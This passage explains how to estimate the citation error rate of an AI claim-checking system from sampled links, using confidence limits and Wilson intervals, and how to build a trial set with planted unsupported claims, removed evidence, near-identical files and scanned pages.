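If 5% of links are wrong, a sample of 30 has a 21% chance of containing no errors, so finding none would not be surprising. That chance falls to 5% when the error rate is about 9.5%. A checker who finds no errors in 30 links can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 10%, but cannot rule out a rate of 8% or 9%. For a sample with no errors, this upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of links checked, which here gives 3/30, or 10%.

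| Links checked, with no errors | Upper limit for the error rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

The table shows that finding no errors in a few links is weak support for a high-stakes product. To claim an error rate below 1%, the developer needs to check about 300 random links and find no errors.

These limits are somewhat too cautious when the sample covers much of a small set. If a report has 60 links and six are bad, a random sample of 30 misses all six about 1.2% of the time, while the formula for independent draws gives 4.2%. With so few links, though, checking them all is usually simplest.

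### Four errors in 50 links

Now suppose the checker finds four bad links in a random sample of 50. The best single estimate of the error rate is 8%, but another sample of 50 could easily contain two errors or seven. The Wilson interval gives a reasonable range:

interval = (*r* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

Here *r* is the observed error rate, 0.08, and *n* is the sample size, 50. The value of *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval, meaning that the method captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated samples. The calculation is

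(0.08 + 0.038 ± 0.084) / 1.077,

which gives an interval from about 3% to 19%. If the sample came from 500 links, the whole set probably contains somewhere between 16 and 94 bad ones.

The simpler formula in many textbooks, *r* ± *z* × √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*), gives 0.5% to 15.5% for the same sample. It works badly when there are few errors. If a reader checks 30 links and finds no errors, it gives a range of 0% to 0%, although 30 links are too few to show that the system makes no errors.

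Both formulas assume that errors are independent, which is often false for uploaded files. If a parser attaches the wrong years to a table, every link to that table may be bad. A sample of 30 links from one report then provides much less information than 30 links from 30 reports. A developer assessing a whole system should sample many files and then a few links from each.

Counting errors separately for ordinary text, tables, scans and charts also helps, because an overall rate of 8% could combine 2% for text and 30% for scans. Each group's sample will be smaller and its interval wider, so an important group may need extra checks.

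Checking a sample of links can miss cases where the system answers "not supported" because its search failed, since there may be no link to sample. The checker should therefore also pick some "not supported" verdicts at random and look through the files for any evidence the search missed.

Comparing two systems takes more checks than people tend to expect. If one system makes four errors in 50 links and another makes eight in 50, that is not good evidence that the first is better, because a difference of that size often arises by chance. Running both on the same claims and files makes the comparison fairer, since neither gets easier material.

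### A trial set with known answers

A random sample shows how a system performs in ordinary use, but it may include few examples of the most dangerous faults. A developer can deliberately create those examples in a trial set, a collection of files and claims with known correct results. The files should resemble real uploads, and any altered facts should be ones a model could not have learned in training.

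| Case | How to make it | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Supported claim | Reword a fact from the file | "Fully supported", with the right passage |
| Planted unsupported claim | Add a detail, drop a condition or change a number | "Partially supported", "not supported" or "contradicted", as the passage warrants |
| Removed evidence | Delete the only supporting passage from the text and the page image | No supporting link |
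| Near-identical files | Upload two editions that differ in one figure | A link to the edition that the claim concerns |
| Scanned page | Print and photograph a page from the original file | The same verdict and place as before, or a notice that the page is unreadable |

The ordinary supported claims are necessary because a system that rejected everything would pass most of the other tests. The planted claims should include small changes, such as turning "up to 95%" into "95%". If every planted claim is about an unrelated subject, the test will only show that the system can recognise a different topic.

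Before removing evidence, the developer should check that no summary, caption or other file repeats it. If the test includes near-identical editions of a file, the developer should write claims about both, because otherwise a system that always cites the newest file could score full marks.

In the best comparisons, the developer tests the same claim on the original page and on its scan, or with the evidence and without it. If the verdict is right for the first version and wrong for the second, the change probably caused the error. Each version needs more than one run.

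The results should include separate scores for the verdict, the file, the page and the highlighted region. Each kind of case should have at least 30 examples, though even 30 with no failures are consistent with an error rate of almost 10%. The same system will get a different total score on a set with 20% planted claims than on one with 60%, so the total is not an estimate of the error rate in ordinary use.

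Part of the set should stay hidden from the people who adjust the prompts and cut-offs, because they may otherwise tune the system to those files. The developer should run the whole set again after any change to the model, parser, search method or prompt.

The developer can use the same trial set to test the human reviewers. After telling them that such tests take place, the developer mixes bad links from the set into their normal work, without red marks or other hints, and counts how many they catch. If they catch 12 of 20, the best estimate of their catch rate is 60%, with a 95% Wilson interval from about 39% to 78%. If 8% of all links are bad and reviewers catch 60% of those, 3.2% of the links are still bad after a person has checked every one.
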